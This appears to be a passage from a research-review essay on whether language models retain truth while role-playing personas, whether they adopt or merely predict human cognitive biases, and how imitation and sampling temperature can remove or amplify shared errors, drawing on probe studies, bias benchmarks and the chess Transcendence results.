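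However, putting a persona in the prompt did lower the probe's scores for every kind of statement, even simple truths, though least for the persona's own errors. On the probe's raw scale in one layer, scores fell by 1.88 for falsehoods the persona would have rejected, 1.61 for truths it would have accepted, and 0.91 for falsehoods it would have believed. After fine-tuning, the falls were 1.67, 1.00 and 0.07. In a later layer, scores again held up better for the persona's errors than for the rejected falsehoods, for all 15 personas and with both prompting and fine-tuning. Before any role-play, the probe had scored both sets of falsehoods about equally low.

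Part of this effect depends little on the particular persona. When the researchers filled Llama's prompt with biographical facts about the other personas, the persona's errors still had an advantage of 0.67 over the rejected falsehoods, compared with 0.88 when the facts matched. Biographical facts about historical people may make old beliefs fit the context better, and the probe may be detecting that fit.

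The size of the shifts also varies more than the table suggests. In a check that gave both kinds of training the same number of examples, Llama trained to play Ada Lovelace shifted by −0.03 after 4,000 examples and by +0.17 after 7,049. Training that produced emergent misalignment shifted it by +0.18 and +0.44 at the same two points. Emergent misalignment therefore still came with a larger shift than role-play in this model, but role-play does not always produce a shift of +0.05.

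### A reading that follows the role

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report results that are much harder to reconcile with a stable record of the truth. They trained probes on the yes-or-no answers of the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3. When a user declared it opposite day and the model started giving reversed answers, the first version of the probe gave reversed readings too. The researchers therefore added opposite-day conversations to the probe's training, with the factual answers still labelled as factual. This should have forced the probe to track truth, whatever answer the situation called for.

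The researchers then fed the model ready-made conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In another, a chatbot starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The probe's readings for general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. But on questions about the conversation's topic, the probe now scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's behaviour changed in the same way. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 percent to zero, but was still 95 percent on general facts.

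The readings could change back just as fast. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing roles and that its knowledge had not changed. That seems right, since knowledge is unlikely to change with each turn of a conversation. But it is a problem for truth probes, because a probe that follows the role measures what is true according to the speaker, and so can't show what the model would conclude if it weren't playing that role.

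Fiction had a much weaker effect. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its readings for related questions hardly changed. They shifted somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model, but still far less than in the conversations. This matches the distinction between author and character. An author can invent people living in the sun without treating the sun as habitable, but a speaker in a conversation has committed to a position and must keep it up.

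Nobody has yet explained why Darwin's beliefs barely moved the readings while the chakra conversation reversed them. Lampinen and colleagues took their readings from the model's own answers, and Sturgeon and colleagues took theirs from statements in the user's message. This may not explain the difference, because Sturgeon's team got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's reply. A more likely reason is that the chakra conversation builds a case on the subject of the test questions, whereas the role-play training data covered matters such as who the persona is and which smells bring back memories. If so, a model that had argued for the aether over several turns might show a reversed reading too.

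### What else a probe might be reading

True statements are often also likely and consistent with the preceding text, so a probe trained on truth may instead be tracking likelihood or coherence, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. In their behavioural tests, a role-playing model defended about 27 percent of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation above average, and about 7 percent of those one standard deviation below. This offers some reassurance that the probe measures something relevant to behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.21.

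They also trained a separate probe to distinguish the falsehoods a persona would believe from those it would reject. It was right 95 percent of the time, and its weights were almost unrelated to those of the truth probe. A model that predicts errors without sharing them would need to store what someone believes separately from what is true. But almost unrelated weights are weak evidence of separate storage by themselves, because two random directions in such a high-dimensional space are nearly always almost unrelated.

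Training can also change how a model encodes truth, so researchers must decide which probe to trust. In one late layer of Llama after Open Character Training, a newly trained probe scored the persona's errors 0.20 higher than the rejected falsehoods. The gap was 0.04 with the original probe and 0.39 with a probe that kept the original weights but used a new scale. The persona's errors scored higher in all three cases, but the largest gap was almost ten times the smallest.

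In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found that probes trained to detect deception in one dataset often did badly on another because they had learned cues peculiar to the first. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 16 open models and found that the activations behind correct answers varied with wording, context and language, and did not become steadily more stable as models grew. A probe may therefore fail to detect a right answer because the question was rephrased.

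All these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, far behind the best systems of late 2026, so it is hard to extrapolate from them. In the Alice and Bob experiment, probes recovered more of the truth from more capable models. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the reversals were strongest in the largest version of Gemma and nearly absent in the smallest. A larger model may be better both at retaining the truth and at fully adopting a role.

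### From false facts to biased reasoning

Believing in the aether is a factual error, not a cognitive bias. A model can store a fact and look it up, but it has to derive the right answer to a new problem like the Linda problem, and it may never do so while writing as an untrained student. Showing that a model retains facts during role-play is therefore only weak evidence that it still reasons soundly internally when it writes a biased answer.

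One study does look inside models for a recognised bias, people's tendency to accept an argument as valid if they find its conclusion believable. An example is "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines", where the conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on 1,280 such arguments. Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61 percent of those with a false one. It rejected 98 percent of invalid arguments with a false conclusion but only 68 percent of those with a true one. The two drops average 35 percentage points.

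Inside the models, the direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" was close to the one that separates "true" from "false". On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models the researchers examined most closely. Adding the truth direction to a model's activations could turn a verdict of "invalid" into "valid". This is the kind of evidence needed to argue that models and people share a process, because the models seem to go through the same intermediate step of using believability in place of validity. When the models reasoned step by step, most of the bias disappeared from their answers, but the two directions remained about as similar as before. The models resemble Kahneman's statistically trained people, who still feel a pull toward the biased answer but override it.

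The models may have acquired this bias without copying biased people. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so training on it gives a model few examples that would teach it to separate validity from truth.

Their study can't show whether a model still represents the right verdict when it gives a wrong one, because they sorted the arguments by the models' own verdicts, mistakes included. Their attempt to remove the bias gave mixed hints. The researchers added a correction to the activations that pushed the models from judging conclusions towards judging arguments. In Qwen3-14B this cut the bias from 21 points to 4 and raised accuracy from 87 to 97 percent, which suggests the model may already have represented the right answers. In Qwen2.5-32B it cut the bias from 35 points to 7, but accuracy rose by less than one point, so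 the correction mostly replaced biased errors with other errors.

For probability judgements, the evidence that a model holds a better hidden answer is weaker still. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma 2 for the probability of a dice result and, separately, for the probability of its opposite. On test questions, the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by 0.14 on average. For probabilities that the researchers extracted from the model's activations, the average difference was only 0.04, but the extraction method was designed to make opposites add up to 1. The extracted probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones, and dividing each pair of stated answers by their sum made them just as consistent. An ordinary probe trained on the true probabilities fitted its training questions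 almost perfectly but failed on new ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that information may get lost when the model puts its judgement into words, but these results give little reason to think that the model had a better judgement than the one it stated.

In neither study did the model play a biased character, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that has a model do so while a probe tests for the right answer. Researchers could write new problems like Linda's and train a probe, with no character in the prompt, to read which of two descriptions is more probable. They would then have the model write the answers of untrained students and of statisticians, and read the probe just as a student gives the wrong answer. If the reading still favoured the more probable description, the model would be representing the right answer while portraying the error. If the reading reversed, it might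 only be following the role, so the researchers would also need to disable the components that carry the character's influence, as Halawi and colleagues did with attention heads, and see whether the right answer came back. They would have to choose the training problems carefully, because the less probable description in a problem like Linda's is always longer and contains the word "and", and a probe could score perfectly by relying on those features alone.

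## Do a model's own judgement and its predictions of people stay separate?

The coin-flip program keeps one loss weight for people and another for its own bets. Given data showing that people are more loss-averse than it had assumed, it would raise the first weight and leave the second unchanged. If a programmer improved its arithmetic, the gamblers in its forecasts would not choose any better. Language models keep their own judgement less separate from their predictions of people. Behaviour that a model has only encountered in descriptions can appear in its own answers, and the people it portrays can show the model's own competence.

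### How often assistants give the biased answer

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million responses. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, which are now several generations old. To illustrate anchoring, the researchers mention that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year, then ask how many people live in Florida. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased, since the true figure is over 20 million.

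The models gave the biased answer in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. The rate depended heavily on the bias. Microsoft's phi-4 showed confirmation bias about 1 percent of the time, anchoring 32 percent, and overattribution (blaming someone's character for behaviour that their circumstances may explain) 51 percent. Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases but increased overattribution.

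These percentages are hard to interpret because they are the share of answers that match the biased option, and a model that answered at random would also match it some of the time. The scoring can also penalise sensible answers. One illustration describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt, and asks which is the therapist. Picking the person in dress trousers counts as bias, but clothes are evidence about jobs, and a good statistician would pick the same person. The survey suggests that biased answers are common in assistants that aren't playing a biased person, but it can't show where the biases come from.

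### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to trace biases to a stage of training. They measured each bias with pairs of prompts. In a test for anchoring, the control prompt asks what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and the treatment prompt first asks whether it will be more than 74 percent. The bias score is

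bias score = average answer to treatment prompts − average answer to control prompts

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the extra material moves the model's answers in the direction in which it moves people's. A negative score means that it moves them the other way.

The researchers started with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the example instructions and answers that developers had used to post-train each one. OLMo's examples, called Tulu-2, are conversations with an assistant. T5's, called Flan, are single questions from more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each base model separately on each set, using three random seeds per combination, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. If the biases came from the examples, models trained on Flan should have similar scores whichever base model they started from.

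The scores followed the base model more closely than the instruction data. Treating each model's 32 scores as coordinates places models with similar biases close together. On average, models with different base models were 12 percent further apart than models with the same one (1.33 against 1.18), while models with different instruction data were only 4 percent further apart than those with the same data (1.28 against 1.24). The silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping fits on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had post-trained.

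With a silhouette score of 0.104, the groups still overlap a great deal. The result also doesn't show that the base models were already biased. The base models scored between −0.03 and 0.09 on the three biases that the paper uses to introduce them. After the developers' own post-training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50 on one form of belief bias (the pull of a believable conclusion). Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pre-training leaves a latent bias, which post-training brings out. Another possibility is that small base models follow such questions badly, so the wording hardly affects their answers.

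The opposite signs are hard to explain if models simply inherit human bias, since both models learned from human text. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the base model's influence need not come from its training text. Even a model with a human-like score might not use a human-like process. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) concludes that models and people decide by different mechanisms.

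Even so, the experiment supports part of the conjecture that a model reuses its predictive machinery when it gives its own answers. Something fixed in pre-training still shaped the answers after training on about 350,000 examples of how an assistant should respond. Post-training has become much more intensive since then, and this study can't show how much of pre-training's influence remains after it.

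### Tenits and Tanas

Biases can also enter a model's answers during a single conversation. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that the two were objectively equal and exchanged one-to-one, but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. They swapped the names in half of the runs. They then asked each model for its "own preferences" between a sure payment and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

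Because the currencies are equal in value, the lottery always pays the equivalent of 10 units. A sure payment of 10 units in either currency is worth the same as the lottery, and a sure payment of 5 units is worth half as much. A model that ignored other people's tastes would treat a sure payment in Tenits like one in Tanas. In 37.5 percent of runs, a sure payment of 10 units was accepted in the popular currency but not in the unpopular one. This fell to 17.0 percent when the payment was 5 units.

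How strongly would someone have to prefer Tenits to justify these choices? Let t be the value that the person puts on one Tenit, measured in Tanas. The lottery is then worth 5t + 5 on average, and a sure payment of s Tenits is worth st, so the payment is better if

st > 5t + 5

With 10 sure Tenits, any preference for Tenits is enough (t > 1), so the model could be using other people's taste to break a tie, which is harmless. With 8, t has to be above 1.67, far higher than anything in the reported choices. With 5, no value of t is high enough, because a half chance of 10 Tenits is already worth 5 Tenits and the lottery offers the Tanas as well. The model copied less as the number of sure Tenits fell, but it still sometimes copied at 5, where the lottery is better on average however much the model likes Tenits.

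In a second study, the models were told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger sum, so this preference isn't evidence that people like one currency more. The effect on the models was still about as large as before, and in every run GPT-4o's explanation described the choices as a sign that people liked Tenits better. Yechiam and Tarabeih regard this as copying behaviour without understanding it. But just before the list of choices, they also wrote in the prompt that people "tend to treat them differently", and a cooperative reader would look for that difference in the list. Some of the students in the Linda experiment may have made a similar inference.

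### Reading about loss aversion

The next experiment gave the models a description of how people responded to a set of coin flips, each of which won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. In one version most people turned down the bet that could lose $5, and in another most accepted even the bet that could lose $6. The models then said which bets they would accept themselves. The researchers used these answers to estimate a loss weight for each run. For example, a model that risks $4 to win $6 but won't risk $5 has a weight between 6/5 and 6/4, so they used the midpoint, 1.35.

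GPT-4o's average weight was about 1.24 after it read about loss-averse people and 1.07 after it read about bolder people. Qwen's weights were 1.74 and about 0.93. The stated number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made no difference, although a reported figure of 60 percent could easily be 15 points off in the smaller group and only about one point off in the larger. This time, copying didn't consistently decrease as its cost rose. GPT-4o copied more on the bet that could lose $5, where refusing gives up 50 cents on average, than on the one that could lose $6, where refusing costs nothing.

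Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models real research to read. GPT-4o's own loss weight was 1.09 when it read nothing. It was 1.79 after the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which puts people's average loss weight at 1.96 and treats this as a bias, and 1.52 after the full paper. After the abstract of a paper that found almost no loss aversion in people, it was 1.04. Qwen reacted much less, with a weight of 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about a bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies in models that read them.

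### Adopting a preference or following the prompt?

Given how these prompts were worded, the models may have been predicting how people would choose, without adopting those preferences themselves. In the runs with real papers, the researchers told the models to answer using only the information provided. The bets also described what "they" would lose before asking whether "you" would accept. A model following that instruction has little to go on except how the people in the paper behaved, so a weight of 1.79 may be its estimate of what an ordinary person would do. Its indifference to sample size fits this reading, since a model that takes the paper's findings as given would answer the same way however many participants the study had.

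Other results also suggest that the models' answers depend on how they interpret the question. When GPT-4o judged all the bets together instead of one after another, the reported behaviour changed its answers only for the bet with equal gains and losses, where both choices are worth the same on average. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to make rational decisions reduces their biases. That instruction changes which knowledge the models use, without adding any knowledge of probability.

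Obedience doesn't fully explain the results, though. In the currency experiments, the model was asked for its own preferences and never told to rely on the text, yet in some runs it still gave up half the money. Even where obedience is the explanation, it doesn't help a user who pastes in an article about nervous investors and then asks whether to take a bet, because that user wants to know whether the bet is any good. If the answer leans towards the investors' fears, the model has adopted their bias. But this bias is less fixed than one left over from pre-training, since GPT-4o's weight was close to neutral when it had read nothing, and each run started without memory of the others.

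A cleaner experiment would ask the model in each run what most people would do, what the bet is worth on average, and whether it would take the bet itself. If the model keeps its predictions of people separate from its own judgement, reading Brown and colleagues should change only its answer about most people. Another useful run would attribute the reported choices to a random-number generator. If the model copied those choices just as readily, the effect would look more like anchoring than imitation of people.

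### Schoolchildren who know too much

A model's own ability can also affect its predictions of people, which is easiest to see when the model plays a child. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged roughly 8 to 11 who had answered questions about short texts. The models were asked to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and told that the student might not always be right. The real pupils in the comparison group averaged 0.687, where 1 is a perfect score. The simulated pupils averaged between 0.956 and 0.985, and the highest score came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the newest models in the test. Random guessing averaged 0.378, yet it produced a spread of scores closer to the real pupils' than the models did.

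Part of this may be a misunderstanding of the word "typical". If most pupils get a question right, the typical answer is the right one, so a model that always gives the typical answer will score nearly 100 percent even if it accurately predicts how often pupils make mistakes. To simulate a realistic class, it would have to pick each answer at random, with the probabilities it predicts for pupils.

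The researchers did leave some randomness in the models' answers, by setting a parameter called temperature to 0.7. This raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which makes likely answers somewhat likelier. Take a question with two options that 68.7 percent of pupils answer correctly. A model with a perfect forecast would then answer correctly with probability

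0.687^(1/0.7) / (0.687^(1/0.7) + 0.313^(1/0.7)) ≈ 0.75

This is above the true rate but far below 0.98, so the temperature setting can't explain the result. Either the models treated the request as one for the most common answer, or they greatly overestimate what ten-year-olds can do.

In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) avoided the ambiguity by asking GPT-4.1 for the probability that a chemistry student would get the next step right. They had data from only ten students, who thought aloud while working through problems and got about 36 percent of the steps right. GPT-4.1's average forecast was 69 percent when it saw only the student's last remark and 83 percent when it also saw the problem and the student's earlier work, so the extra information made the forecast worse. When asked for a yes or no instead, the model predicted success on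 42 percent of steps with only the last remark and 56 percent with the extra information, so the size of the error depends a good deal on how one asks.

GPT-4.1 also imitated the students' thinking poorly. One student said only "Two atoms", but when GPT-4.1 simulated a novice starting from the same remark, it reconstructed the whole problem and laid out a multi-step solution.

### Competence leakage

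*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) calls this competence leakage, meaning that a model shows knowledge or skill that the person it portrays is supposed to lack. The paper studies simulated pupils that teachers practise on. Each pupil has a written profile listing what the child knows and which misconceptions it must keep. In a lesson on subtraction with borrowing, 66.9 percent of the departures from the profile involved knowledge the child should not have had, and 12.4 percent involved insight it should not have had, such as noticing its own misconception. The researchers chose only conversations with at least one departure, so these figures describe the kinds of departure, not how often they happen.

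Xu and colleagues then took the moments at which a simulated pupil had shown too much competence and gave the teacher's question to several models again. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original failures, failed again on 61.7 percent of the subtraction cases when given only the question, and on 90.0 percent when its instructions also included the preceding conversation. For a science lesson, the figures were 21.6 and 47.1 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that in a longer exchange the model has to maintain the misconception while also responding to a teacher, and that these demands conflict. This seems plausible, because a good teacher's questions are designed to lead a child to the right answer, and developers train assistants to be helpful.

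### Gambles for "you" and for "a person"

The most direct way to test for separation is to give a model the same problem twice, once as its own decision and once as a prediction of what people would choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, did this with 9,831 pairs of gambles for which they had records of people's choices. They compared the answers with the rule of taking the gamble that pays more on average. For GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, the correlations were as follows:

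| Whose choices | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with people's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's predictions of a person | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o's own choices | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | – |

The numbers in the first two rows are almost the same, whereas a system that kept its own judgement apart from its model of people would have very different ones. Asking GPT-4o what percentage of people would choose each gamble removes the problem with "typical" answers, but it lowered the correlation with the rule only to 0.85.

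When the models reasoned step by step, their answers also stopped varying. In a sample of 1,000 problems, repeated runs on a problem always gave the same choice, as if everyone facing those gambles would choose alike. A forecast that gives one choice a probability of 1 has infinite log loss as soon as one person chooses differently, so pre-training is unlikely to have taught the models such certainty. It may come from the habit of working out an answer and then committing to it.

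Leaving out the reasoning lowered the correlation of GPT-4o's predictions with both people's choices (to 0.48) and the rule (to 0.28). To try to explain GPT-4 Turbo's predictions in this condition, Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to them. The best fit was a mixture in which people usually treat probabilities correctly and occasionally ignore them, which is not how people actually distort probabilities.

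Both prompts said that whoever was choosing had "the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which comes close to stating the rule. This weakens the result, because a model that took the goal literally would do the same calculation in both cases and have no reason to account for loss aversion.

A second explanation for why models overestimate people's rationality doesn't depend on the models' own competence. As Saxe noted, people usually expect others to be more logical than they are, and they may write accordingly. In another task, Liu and colleagues asked how strongly various choices between bags of sweets suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, which closely matches a theory in which others choose rationally. So a model that overestimates people's rationality may have learned this error from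 people.

### Unable to err, or not inclined to?

Several changes of instructions improve a model's predictions of people, which would not happen if the model could not represent mistakes. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey, its predictions became less rational and matched human choices better, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 when it was asked about people of various ages and both sexes. The model could evidently predict less rational choices, but it did not do so when asked about people.

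Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026), in *BEAGLE*, provide stronger evidence from programming exercises. When they only told Gemini 2.0 Flash to act as a novice, it solved the exercise in all 50 runs. They then split the work between two copies of the model. One decides what the student will try next, subject to a list of concepts that the student has not learned. The other writes code that follows this plan and has no instructions to diagnose anything. These simulated students solved the exercise only 10 percent of the time and repeatedly made the same kind of error, as real beginners do. When 71 people tried to tell the simulated students' work from that of real students, 52.8 percent of their judgements were right, about what guessing would achieve. When the researchers merged the two roles again, the model went back to quietly correcting its own deliberate mistakes.

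So a model can write a convincing mistake when given a list of missing concepts, but this doesn't show that it knows which mistakes novices make, because the list came from outside the model. Balog and Bakken's remedy for their simulated pupils, which were too capable, has a similar limitation. They let the model extract only a few statements from the text and answer from those alone, which brought the scores closer to those of real pupils. But a model that errs because it can't use the rest of the text doesn't know the answer, so it isn't portraying a child's error.

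Portraying human error therefore requires both predicting which mistake a person would make and writing it down without correcting it. The difference between these abilities may explain why the evidence on stronger models seems to conflict. Balog and Bakken's more capable models were worse at playing pupils, while Xu and colleagues' more capable models generally leaked less. Xu and colleagues picked their cases from GPT-5.3-chat's failures, however, which puts that model at a disadvantage. They also gave their models a written profile of what to get wrong, and stronger models are better at following instructions. Balog and Bakken's models had to work out what a ten-year-old would miss. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason did not help it stay in character, and in longer conversations it leaked slightly more.

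The researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues blame training on human preferences, which rewards correct solutions even when the user has asked for a novice. Borchers and colleagues put more weight on the training text, where experts wrote most of the worked solutions and left out the hesitations. They compare the result to the "expert blind spot" of human teachers who forget what beginners find hard. If the training text were the whole explanation, base models' own judgement should leak into their predictions as much as assistants' does. Shapira and colleagues found that base models were better at predicting games, which suggests that post-training causes at least part of the leakage, although games and schoolwork may differ.

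### How far the separation holds

Models do sometimes judge others by a different standard from their own. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and asked how likely each was to be the doctor. Both models answered roughly as Bayes' rule requires, taking into account their own estimates of the share of men among doctors. But when they read about a person who had reasoned the same way, they condemned that person more strongly than people do. This is hardly the separation that the actress comparison would lead us to expect. The people in the original experiment had the same double standard, so a model could have learned even this separation from human text.

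These experiments show that language models seldom reliably separate their own judgement from their predictions of other people's unless the prompt names the misconception, supplies the flawed plan or asks for a rational decision. When a prompt mentions how people behave and then asks for advice, or asks what a person would do but describes the problem as an arithmetic problem, the model often gives much the same answer whether it is asked for advice or a prediction. The experiments give no reason to think that models are incapable of keeping the two apart.

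## Can imitation alone remove human errors?

A model that has only learned to imitate people can make fewer mistakes than any of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved this for an idealised model and demonstrated it in chess. The result suggests a simple reason why a language model, even without post-training, might get the Linda problem right when most people get it wrong. Whether this explanation works depends on whether people make different mistakes or the same one.

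### What a perfect imitator learns

Zhang and colleagues imagine k sources, where source i answers question x with y with probability f_i(y | x). A randomly chosen source answers each question in the training data. A model with unlimited data and capacity then minimises its log loss by matching the average of the sources' probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y | x)

Each answer gets a reward, such as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The model "transcends" its sources if its average reward on the test questions is higher than the best source's.

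By Proposition 1, a model that samples its answers from f̄ never has a higher expected reward than its best source, because its expected reward is the average of the sources' rewards. If three sources are right 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time, the model is right 60 percent of the time, however much data it has.

Proposition 2 concerns a model that always gives its likeliest answer. If that model would beat the best source, then so would a model that samples at any low enough temperature, and the reverse also holds. Temperature, which Balog and Bakken set to 0.7 for their simulated pupils, changes how a model chooses among its answers but not what it has learned. At temperature T, an answer with probability p(y) gets the new probability

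p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ_z p(z)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible answers z. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and as T approaches zero the likeliest answer's probability approaches 1. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula, with the same limit.)

Choosing the likeliest answer amounts to taking a vote. If each source always gives the same answer to a question, f̄(y | x) is the share of sources that give y, so the likeliest answer is the one with the most votes. This answer can be right even if every source is usually wrong. Suppose two sources each give the right answer 45 percent of the time, but the first otherwise makes mistake A and the second makes mistake B. In their average, the right answer has a probability of 45 percent and each mistake has 27.5 percent. In this example, choosing the likeliest answer is always right, while sampling from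 the average is right 45 percent of the time.

A model can outperform even a single source by choosing the answer that source gives most often. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an expert who knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random, since the best answer is still the expert's most common one.

### Learning chess from weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on games from the website Lichess, using only games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the written moves and the result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated the models by having them play the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

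At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. They surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the propositions imply. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In 100 games against the weakest version of Stockfish, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent, so the vote still missed the best move most of the time. But a weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder loses the game, and if players blunder in different ways, the vote leaves those blunders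 out.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that this relationship does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. As evidence, they report that the entropy of players' moves in common positions fell as the rating limit rose.

This explanation is plausible but not well established. Entropy also falls when more players find the same good move, so the measurement doesn't show that stronger players' mistakes are more alike. The measurement covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in between occur only once. The other two models also ended up near 1500, which may be about as well as such a small model can play without being given the board.

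### When most people make the same mistake

Suppose that 40 percent of players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly between four others, with 15 percent each. The best move wins the vote, although most players miss it. Now suppose that 85 percent of people commit the conjunction fallacy about Linda and 15 percent answer correctly. Lowering the temperature has opposite effects in the two cases:

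| Temperature | Chance of the best chess move | Chance of the correct answer about Linda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 0.1% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The error rate falls from 60 percent to zero in chess but rises from 85 to 100 percent on the Linda problem, where the model becomes more biased than the people it learned from.

Political theorists know this as the unwelcome half of Condorcet's jury theorem. As Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, put it, a majority is virtually certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and virtually certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. It doesn't take many voters for this to matter. If three people each have a 15 percent chance of answering correctly, the chance that at least two of them do is

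3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.06

When there are only two possible answers, a model's most likely answer switches abruptly at 50 percent. Of Tversky and Kahneman's students who chose a bet, 56 percent committed the fallacy, so a model that imitated them at near-zero temperature would always commit it. Among the statistically trained graduates, 36 percent did, so a model that imitated them at that temperature would never commit it. If a model's forecast of the fallacy fell from 51 to 49 percent, a tester who saw only its most likely answers would see the bias disappear, although the model's prediction of human answers had barely changed.

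The same holds for numerical estimates. If people's estimates are off by a shared amount b, with independent scatter of variance v around it, the expected squared error of the average of n estimates is

b² + v/n

Averaging more people reduces only the second term. With a shared error of 20 points and a standard deviation of 15, a typical individual error is √(400 + 225) = 25 points. The average of 100 people has a typical error of just over 20 points, and adding more people can't bring it below 20.

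Whether averaging reduces anchoring errors depends on whether the writers saw the same starting number. If they saw different numbers, they err in different directions, and some of their errors cancel. But if the wheel of fortune in a prompt stopped at 65, the predictor has to imitate people who saw 65, and averaging their answers only gives a more precise estimate of their biased answer.

Votes among real people go wrong in this way too. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found that most people wrongly accept that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, presumably because it is big and famous. They also asked art professionals to judge the prices of twentieth-century works. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority was right only 10 percent of the time.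 The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each of them.

Experience doesn't necessarily reduce bias. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, followed American football fans who bet more than $20,000 over a season. When the terms of the bet were set against favourites, the fans still backed them too often, even if they knew this, and the bias grew as the season went on. When fans estimated the difference in points instead, their predictions were unbiased. So an imitator's bias could also disappear because it was prompted for something that people judge well, without any change in the model.

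Averaging therefore removes scattered mistakes and strengthens shared ones. Cognitive biases are systematic by definition, so if most of the people a model imitates share a bias, averaging can't explain why the model lacks it.

### Votes among a model's own answers

Outside chess, the effect of temperature is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on multiple-choice problems and found no significant difference in performance between temperatures of 0 and 1. One possible reason is that finished assistants often give nearly the same answer every time, as GPT-4o did when it reasoned about gambles, so lowering the temperature removes little variation.

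Raising the temperature does not remove a bias either. *B-score* (2025), which studies biases in models' repeated answers, found that GPT-4o favours the digit 7 and still gave it about 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1.5. High temperatures spread the answers out without regard to which are better.

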